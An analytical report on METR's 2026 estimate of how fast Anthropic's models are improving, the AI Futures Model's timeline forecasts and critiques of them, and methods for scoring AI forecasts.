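METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, measured how fast the company's models were improving rather than how much faster its people worked. The researchers then tried to work out how much of the change AI had caused.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring acceleration collected data for them and commented on their analysis.

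Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the models made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

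The acceleration is hard to see in released models alone. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6 and found a gain of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, but the later Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. Adding a single 5.8-point jump to the usual 13.6 would make a year's gain 1.4 times as large, even if the underlying pace never changed.

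The unreleased models make a one-time jump less likely. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and thezvi argues that their scores no longer fit a single jump followed by the old pace. Infobae reports that the models also account for METR's estimate being higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5. The strongest evidence that the pace changed therefore comes from models that outsiders can't test.

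| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, the same data analysed in different ways | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it) |

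The range of 1.1 to 2.9 matters as much as the confidence interval. The confidence interval shows how much the estimate could vary by chance, assuming the analyst chose the right method. The wider range shows how much the estimate varies when METR changes the method, and its lower end means hardly any acceleration.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make Anthropic's trend the better guide to real ability. Other figures for the whole industry are closer to the lower estimate. OpenAI's figure for the yearly gain in ECI scores since August 2025 is only about 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure for the yearly gain since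 late 2024, though the two periods overlap.

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" because the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. METR is less sure about broader work, where Naam's objection applies. The best models also already solve nearly everything in many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

### Whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold

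Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting it requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

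In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It told Anthropic's readers that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

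In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The two sides' estimates are very close. The index's interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish an acceleration of 1.9 from one of 2.1, so the index can't settle whether Anthropic has passed a threshold of exactly two. The result also depends on which earlier period counts as the fastest sustained one. METR's ratio uses an average over the whole earlier period, and using the fastest stretch within that period instead would give a lower number.

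Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the threshold. That analysis would be more useful if it gave AECI results for several baselines and explained how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from other causes.

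### Compute and other possible causes

Faster progress in AI models could have causes other than AI's contribution to research. The most obvious is more computing power, which Todd suggested as a possible explanation for Mythos Preview's scores.

Growth in compute at the usual rate can't explain a change in the pace of progress, because it contributes equally before and after the change. To explain a speedup, compute would have to grow much faster than before. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow fourfold a year, so effective compute grew 16-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means effective compute grows 16 × 16 = 256-fold a year. If efficiency still grew only fourfold, training compute would have to grow 64-fold.

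METR saw Anthropic's records of training compute in each main area of its work and is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration. Outsiders can't check those records, but a jump anywhere near 64-fold would be difficult to hide. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. METR's firm statement covers only training, so compute used for experiments and by coding agents could still have made a smaller contribution.

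Better training methods are a stronger rival explanation. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted most of its data best. The line for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep. Developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer at about the same time, so Epoch AI couldn't tell which change was responsible. It found no acceleration in one of its four measures.

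This complicates METR's baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025 and so includes many months before Anthropic released a reasoning model. Part of the ratio of 1.9 could come from comparing a period when only some leading models were reasoning models with a year when all of them were. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It also lists an unusually low growth rate in Anthropic's early years among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

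METR nonetheless guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that AI's contribution has grown over time. Most of its reasons are in the material that Anthropic removed. Part of the argument seems to work by elimination, judging from the German translation of METR's summary reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Improvements get harder to find, so a large acceleration without faster growth in compute would need some other input to grow remarkably fast, and AI labour is an obvious candidate. But this argument is weak if it overlooks other explanations, and better training methods could produce the same result for a year or two without any help from AI.

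If the acceleration is 1.9 and AI causes 80% of the excess over 1, then AI alone accounts for an acceleration of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. At the lower end of METR's judgement, the acceleration is 1.3 and AI causes just over half the excess, so AI alone accounts for about 1.15. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to thezvi. METR's central estimate is well above his forecast, but its range of uncertainty overlaps it.

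So far, AI contributes to AI research mainly by helping people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". If people still direct nearly all the important work, further acceleration depends on AI either making them even faster or starting to work without them.

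METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information. The conclusion also extends only to about October 2027, before most of the expected constraints on chips, power and money take effect, so it is compatible with forecasts of a slowdown around 2030.

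The estimate could also be too low. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and evidence that AECI has sometimes understated how fast models' abilities outside tests have grown. The second point contradicts Naam's criticism. The index could miss some real improvements and exaggerate others, since models may improve at different rates on work as varied as running experiments and giving advice.

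AECI scores for 2027 should help distinguish between the explanations. If AI is the main cause and keeps getting better at research, Anthropic's models should gain at least 26 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 13.6. If better training methods gave a one-time boost, the gain should fall back towards the earlier rate. Anthropic would need to add harder benchmarks for this test to work, because saturated ones would make progress appear to slow whatever the cause.

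### Comparing a twelvefold uplift with a twofold acceleration

The staff polls and the capabilities index, AECI, seem consistent, though this may not mean that either confirms the other. If research output rises with labour to the power of 0.25, the 12-fold uplift from the polls makes research 12^0.25 = 1.86 times as productive, which is close to the 1.9-fold acceleration in AECI.

The agreement can't show that the polls are accurate, because almost any poll result between 5 and 60 would have landed inside METR's confidence interval. Taking a fourth root brings very different numbers close together, so a fivefold uplift becomes 1.5 and a 60-fold uplift becomes 2.8. METR also considers the polls very weak evidence.

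The exponent is also a guess, taken from the middle of the range that Thomas Kwa assumed for his model. Other researchers' estimates imply different values. In its July note, METR guesses that research as a whole would be twice as fast when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calculates that a true fourfold increase in productivity would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. The table applies the exponent implied by each estimate to the 12-fold poll result.

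| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Speed-up from a 12-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Kwa's range | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Middle of Kwa's range | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| Top of Kwa's range | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| Redwood Research (fourfold gives 1.75) | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| METR's July note (3.5-fold gives 2) | 0.55 | 4.0 |

If METR's July guess is right, either employees greatly overestimate their uplift or something else is holding progress back. Redwood Research thought employees had greatly overestimated it in the poll for Mythos Preview. It considered a fourfold uplift very unlikely and guessed about 1.55-fold.

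The comparison would still be flawed even if the polls and the exponent were both correct. The 1.86 is a speed-up in algorithmic research, whereas AECI reflects everything that makes models better, including training compute, which METR is confident didn't speed up. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which is consistent with algorithms normally supplying between half and two-thirds of progress. If they do, speeding up algorithmic research by a factor of 1.86 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6.

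Cotra still finds the polls surprisingly consistent with METR's result, but she calculates differently. Because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration AI caused, she starts from algorithms improving two to three times as fast. She gives labour and compute equal weight, so labour must rise by the square of this, or four- to ninefold. She then raises the estimate to about tenfold because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Her exponent of 0.5 for labour is twice the one that gives 1.86, but both calculations end up near the same poll result because they make different adjustments. Forecasters have enough freedom in choosing the exponent and the adjustments to make the polls fit most accelerations.

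To improve polls, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about value instead of asking employees about speed. It also suggests asking workers how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep using AI tools for that month, and then, with some probability, actually taking their access away. The median worker in its survey claimed 29%. The chance of losing access would give people a reason to answer carefully. A company could also compare the work of those who lost access with the work of those who kept it, which would be a randomized trial that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. At an AI company whose researchers believe AI makes them 12 times as productive, each person's month without it could feel like losing nearly a year of unassisted work.

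## Checking a complete timeline model: the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, uses three stages to combine estimates of computing growth, time horizons and uplift into a forecast date. Outsiders can check it step by step on a website that explains the model and lets anyone change the values and see the new date. An earlier version, published with the AI 2027 scenario, has already undergone a hostile and very thorough check.

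### Three stages and many random draws

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that would be as productive on its own as a company's human programmers are without AI, while using at most 5% of the company's computing power. The December model used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable such an AI must be. It converted the trend in horizons over time into a trend over effective compute, then extended that trend to find the level of effective compute at which the horizon would be as long as the forecaster thought an Automated Coder needed. As AI takes over more coding tasks, research speeds up and the company reaches that level sooner.

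The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. This stage is short if faster coding speeds up research a lot and if AI already has good research taste when it masters coding. A shortage of computing power for experiments makes it longer.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas get harder to find. At Eli Lifland's median values, the growing difficulty outweighs the improvement in taste, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter instead.

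The main inputs to the AI Futures Model that change over time are the leading company's computing power and its human staff. Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR approximates the compute series after 2030 with annual growth that slows from twofold to 1.25-fold by 2058. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecasters, called the input series somewhat rough. Nobody had updated them since December, although he had since raised his forecast of how much companies would spend on AI.

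To allow for uncertainty, the project uses a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with parameters drawn at random from ranges. If 40% of the runs reach the Automated Coder by a given year, the estimated chance of reaching it by then is 40%. Some of the draws are correlated. A run with fast progress in coding is more likely to have fast progress in taste, so runs that reach the Automated Coder early also tend to have short later stages.

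The simulation covers uncertainty about the parameters but not about what the model leaves out, so the forecasters adjust its output by hand. In December, Lifland moved the date by which he was 90% confident of an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085. In August, the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60%. A date quoted from this project is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it comes from before or after these adjustments.

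### Measured, estimated and guessed inputs

The table sorts the inputs that matter most by where their values come from. Most of the figures are from August 2026.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons of released models | Hours for the best models | Measured by METR |
| Present capability | ECI score of 161, rising 15 points a year | Measured by Epoch AI |
| Present coding uplift | 2-fold (Daniel Kokotajlo) | Estimated from surveys, trials and colleagues' views |
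| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | Estimated from surveys and colleagues' views |
| Advantage of the best researcher's taste over the median one's | 4-fold (Lifland) | Estimated, partly from an unpublished evaluation |
| Speed at which AI's taste improves | Varies by forecaster | Estimated from AI's past progress through the human range on other measures |
| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | A month to over a century | Guessed |
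| Change in difficulty with each doubling of the horizon | 8% easier each time | Guessed |
| Ceiling of the curve for automated coding | 105% | Guessed |

Even the measured inputs involve some judgement. Kokotajlo noted that the people who set the human times for METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled. He also pointed out that METR's curve-fitting can give a model a shorter horizon when the model gets better at some of the tasks.

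The guessed inputs are far more uncertain. In December, Kokotajlo was still asking whether an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of one month or 100 years.

### A parameter worth two decades

The input that could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, in Kwa's account, is the doubling difficulty growth factor, d. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, the next takes d times as many, the one after that d² times as many, and so on. The total for n doublings, when d isn't 1, is

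tenfold increases needed = (tenfold increases for the first doubling) × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is 1, every doubling is equally hard, and the horizon grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute. When d is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of compute. When d is above 1, each doubling is harder than the last.

The next table shows the effect in a simplified case. The 80% horizon starts at one hour, the value for Claude Opus 4.6, and effective compute grows at a steady rate that makes the horizon's first doubling take four months.

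| d | Months for three doublings | Months to one work-month | Months to 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.8 | 22 | 34 |
| 0.92 (Lifland's median) | 11.1 | 23 | 39 |
| 0.95 | 11.4 | 25 | 48 |
| 1.00 | 12.0 | 30 | 72 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 35 | 112 |

After three doublings, the dates predicted with a d of 0.90 and a d of 1.00 differ by little more than a month, well within METR's margin of error for a single model. Data from before 2023 are also little help in telling the two values apart, because they cover few models, and METR measured those on a different set of very short tasks.

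The last two columns show why changing one input at a time can mislead. Raising d from 0.90 to 1.00 delays the milestone by eight months if an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one work-month, but by more than three years if it needs 125 work-years. A forecaster who assumes a low requirement and varies only d could wrongly conclude that d hardly matters. The full model's range is even wider, presumably because its compute growth slows in the 2030s, when the last doublings would happen.

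With so little data, Lifland relied on his experience of coding projects. He estimated how much harder it is to go from one-hour to four-hour tasks than from one-week to four-week tasks, and his answer implied a d of about 0.93. Comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He settled on 0.92 because 0.7 fits past data badly and looked too aggressive next to other trends. His answers suggest that d falls as tasks get longer, but he found no comparably simple formula that fitted them better.

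Kokotajlo tried the exponential version, setting d to 1 and leaving his other values unchanged. This delayed his Automated Coder date by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

Changing a model's parameters can't reveal mistakes in its equations, which can matter more than the parameter values. With Lifland's median values, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder (a somewhat more demanding milestone) in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about one of those five years to new parameter values and another to slower projected growth in compute and staff. Most of the other three come from changes in the equations, which now include the compute used for experiments and the growing difficulty of research.

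### Adding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. One extrapolates coding uplift and the other extrapolates revenue. The project calls these methods anchors, and there are now three, including the original one based on time horizon.

Readers can work out a simple version of the uplift anchor by hand. Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

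| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Automated Coder, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Milestone at an uplift of 32 (the full model's median) | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 (Anthropic's April survey) | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | Early 2030 |

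The required uplift, which nobody can observe yet, has the smallest effect in the table. Today's uplift and its doubling time have larger effects, but existing measurements of both are poor.

The forecasters estimated the doubling time from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, seven months later, 4 for Mythos Preview. Uplift minus 1 rose 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was well above the usual trend in capability. But the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the 4 is a geometric mean from the other survey. If the first figure should have been 1.5, the same calculation and adjustment would give a doubling time of almost five months. Kokotajlo chose five months for a different reason, partly deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who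 thought the growth was slower.

The full model uses uplift less directly, to fit an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of capability. Today's uplift determines one point on the curve, and uplift's current growth rate determines the slope at that point. The forecasters can then read off the capability at which the curve reaches 100%. With the time-horizon or revenue anchor, they instead specify that capability in advance and fit the curve to it.

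A commenter on the August update asked why any speed-up, however large, should mean that a company could dismiss its programmers. The objection is serious because, under Amdahl's law, a 20-fold speed-up still leaves 5% of the work to people, and a company that dismissed them would finish nothing. The full model avoids this problem because its curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so it crosses 100% at a finite level of capability. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. With the middle slope and growth rate from his own model, lowering the ceiling to 101% would delay full automation by about 20 months.

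The revenue anchor assumes that the leading AI company's yearly revenue multiplies by a constant factor for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far it has grown tenfold for every 15 points, or about tenfold a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow and use five- to sevenfold a year as their current rate. They guess what the company's yearly revenue will be when it first builds an Automated Coder. For example, if revenue starts at $50 billion and grows sixfold a year, it reaches $1 trillion in 20 months and $10 trillion in 35. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also rises when a company raises its prices or uses more of its chips to serve customers.

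Each forecaster runs the model once with each anchor, then combines the three results using their own weights, giving uplift the most weight. Suppose the weights are 50% for uplift, 30% for time horizon and 20% for revenue, and the anchors give chances of 60%, 50% and 40% by some date. The combined chance is 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 53%. Combining probabilities keeps the disagreement between anchors in the forecast, whereas averaging the three median dates would hide it.

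All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the anchors are not fully independent, because they share the same projections of compute and staff and most of the same equations. If compute grows much more slowly than projected, all three dates will be too early. The forecasters also admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before he chose his values.

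### What an outsider found in the earlier model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal, examines the roughly 300 lines of code behind the scenario's timeline. It focuses more on the model's structure than on its numbers.

One test was to enter absurd values. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to a curve that started from a 15-minute horizon, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later doubling 10% shorter than the last. The horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 45 months, even if today's horizon is a nanosecond and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a trillion years. The forecasters also treated the 10% as certain, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

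One of their several arguments for this shape was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if companies used to wait seven months and now wait one, release dates make progress look faster than it was. That counts against the shape, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The model also gave an implausible result when run backwards. Its factor for how much AI speeds up research was about 0.6 for 2022, but it should be at least 1 if AI helps at all.

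The text and the code also differed. The forecasters' preferred method appeared to start from a curve fitted to scores on METR's RE-Bench, which predicted that AI would match the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027. The code instead used ranges that the forecasters had entered directly. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and he replied that the curve had informed these estimates. The project also widely shared a graph that came from neither version of the model. Its caption described doublings that got 15% easier each time, while the code used 10%.

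Finally, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. To show how much forecasts from the same data can differ, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend, without endorsing any of them. The table shows when these curves meet the two AI 2027 forecasters' requirements for a superhuman coder.

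| Curve | 80% horizon of 1.5 months | 80% horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster-than-exponential curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Smooth acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

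Later measurements count heavily against the two fastest curves, which reach a horizon of about 250 hours (1.5 work-months) by mid-2026. Mythos Preview's horizon of four hours in April fits the third curve much better, though it doesn't rule out that horizons will level off at 10 hours.

### The correction and the remaining dispute

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) attributes the backwards result largely to a bug. The code interpolated AI's research speed-up between 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the milestone. For the halfway point, it used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to subtract 1 from each number first, take the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, and add the 1 back, which gives 1.87. The model had therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone.

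Fixing this bug alone moved the median date about nine months later. After further corrections, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project paid both critics $500.

The corrected model also fits past horizons better when growth is faster than exponential, though the forecasters call this partly luck because they hadn't tested the fit before publication. They rejected the nanosecond test, arguing that if doublings get easier as horizons grow, a model with a much shorter horizon would also have a longer doubling time. Nobody should therefore lower the starting horizon without raising the doubling time, they said. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but the code let users change the starting horizon alone and gave no warning.

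The main dispute is still about the shape of the curve. The forecasters now think they gave faster-than-exponential growth too little weight. They argue that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, which it can reach only if growth eventually becomes faster than exponential. To support this, Lifland imagines programmers who work 100 times faster than normal and so could attempt a task 100 times in the time allowed. If they can recognize a success, a 2% chance per attempt gives them an 87% chance overall.

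titotal finds infinite horizons implausible and suspects that long tasks are especially hard for AI, because there are fewer worked examples to learn from. Lifland's argument makes very long horizons more plausible, but it doesn't establish when growth starts to exceed an exponential. He expects this at horizons of weeks to months, which METR can't yet measure.

Titotal and AI Futures Project also disagree about how to use such models. Titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor a good record of fitting data. AI Futures Project replies that some decisions depend on a timeline anyway. Somebody who spends three years at law school is assuming that AI won't soon make the degree worthless, even if they never estimate a date. The corrections suggest that such a person could use the model to judge whether 2027 was a serious possibility, but not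 to choose between 2027 and 2029.

### Repeating the audit on other models

Most of these checks need only the published code, a spreadsheet and some patience. They can be done in this order:

1. Write down the milestone as the code defines it, including any limits on cost or speed. Note whether the headline date is the model's output or a forecaster's adjusted view.
2. Label each input as measured, estimated or guessed, and record when somebody last updated it.
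3. Run the code with the published values and trace each published graph to the result. If deleting a fitted curve leaves the date unchanged, that curve isn't evidence for the date.
4. Change one input at a time across a range that a critic would accept, and record the shift in months. Then change the most influential inputs in pairs.
5. Enter absurd values and check that the output responds sensibly.
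6. Run the model backwards and compare it with past measurements.
7. Fit a rival curve with the same number of adjustable parameters and report both dates.
8. List which inputs and equations supposedly independent methods share.
9. Name a future measurement that would count against the model, with a date.

We can try the sixth check on the simple uplift formula from August. Run backwards from an uplift of 2 in August 2026, the formula gives about 1.22 for September 2025, close to the 1.25 that Anthropic's staff reported, and 1.08 for February 2025. But METR's first trial, which used models from early 2025, found a 19% slowdown, or an uplift of about 0.84. The formula can't produce an uplift below 1, because it repeatedly halves the amount above 1, which always stays positive.

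The formula may still describe the period since AI became useful to experienced programmers, but that period is only about a year long. AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has, but Kokotajlo's values extend this one by 21 months. For the ninth check, those values imply an uplift of 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June 2027. If a well-run trial found an uplift below 2 in June, the formula had the wrong starting point, the wrong doubling time or both.

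## Grading forecasts and revising them

A near-term prediction, such as an uplift of 3 by January 2027, lets people test a timeline well before its milestone is due. One hit or miss proves little, so graders need to combine many results and compare them with those of a simple baseline forecast. They also need a record of old forecasts, because forecasters keep changing their dates.

### Scoring a probability

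The most common grade for a yes-or-no prediction is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included questions about AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier contests, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. On three AI benchmark questions due to be settled that summer, the superforecasters had given 7 to 20% chances to the results that AI achieved, and the experts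 21 to 44%. The experts did better on all four questions, but these aren't independent tests, because a single unexpected burst of progress could have made all four forecasts too low.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming to be certain it will happen would raise that to 0.30. If graders used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the honest forecast would have an expected score of 0.42 and the certain one 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

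A forecast can be graded only if people can agree on whether the predicted event happened. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date for "powerful AI", but says it is unfortunate that the company described the event vaguely and made no predictions for the years before it. The post therefore tries to define the event more precisely and to work out what progress up to 2027 would have to look like if Anthropic were right.

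### Comparison with a simple trend

A forecaster can get good scores by answering easy questions. Graders can account for this by comparing the forecaster's scores with those of a simple rule, such as "the trend continues", on the same questions.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extrapolating the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave slightly under 20 hours, and she had added a little in case progress had sped up.

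The table compares the scores of her forecast and a forecast based on that trend for three possible results. Each score is the average across three questions: whether the horizon exceeds 15 hours, 24 hours and 40 hours. The trend forecast has a median of 19 hours and is assumed to have the same spread as hers.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Cotra's score | Trend's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.11 | 0.08 |
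| 30 hours | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 50 hours | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Her adjustment pays off if the horizon reaches 30 hours and costs her a little if it stops at 20.

Seven weeks later Cotra already considered her forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Even if horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months from there, they would still have reached about 35 hours by the end of December. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Imprecise measurement may also prevent anyone from grading her forecast, because METR's old tasks give no reliable readings above 16 hours.

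The grading date can also affect which forecast looks more accurate. METR's trend has horizons doubling every seven months. Starting from o3's 80% horizon of 20 minutes in April 2025, it gives 54 minutes for February 2026 and doesn't reach four hours until May 2027. In February 2026 the best model had an 80% horizon of one hour, so METR's trend looked accurate and the much steeper AI 2027 curve looked far off. Judged by Naam's estimate for Mythos Preview two months later, the AI 2027 curve was about four months too early and METR's trend about 13 months too late.

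### How AI 2027's predictions turned out

AI 2027 attaches dates to many numerical predictions, so its forecasters could start grading it before 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved as a percentage of its pace in the scenario. In February 2026, their overall estimate was about 65%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

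That 65% depends on how they combined the results. Averaging within categories first gave 58 to 66%, depending on the method, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For example, if a scenario makes four benchmark predictions, all at 90% of the predicted pace, and one uplift prediction at 20%, the mean over the five predictions is 76% and the median is 90%, but the mean of the two categories is 55%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category first, which seems right, since otherwise a forecaster could raise the overall figure by adding more predictions of the kind that usually succeed.

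The overall figure also hides a very low result for uplift, which had moved at only about 17% of the predicted pace. Uplift is central to the scenario because its intelligence explosion comes from AI speeding up research, and benchmark scores and data centres are only indirect evidence of that speedup. However, the figure is low partly because, as AI Futures Project explains, the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Research can therefore be well behind schedule even if uplift has grown quickly from its lower starting point, which a single pace figure doesn't show.

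A pace converts easily into dates. The scenario runs from April 2025 and goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Dividing the months to each event by the pace gives these results:

| Pace | Where it comes from | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Uplift alone | Mid-2035 | Mid-2041 |
| 65% | Overall figure in February 2026 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
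| 75% | Preliminary figure in July 2026 | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 90% | Top of the range in August 2026 | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Most ways of averaging change the first date by less than a year, but grading by uplift alone would make it almost eight years later than the February figure. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to reduce the pace, before counting any help from AI.

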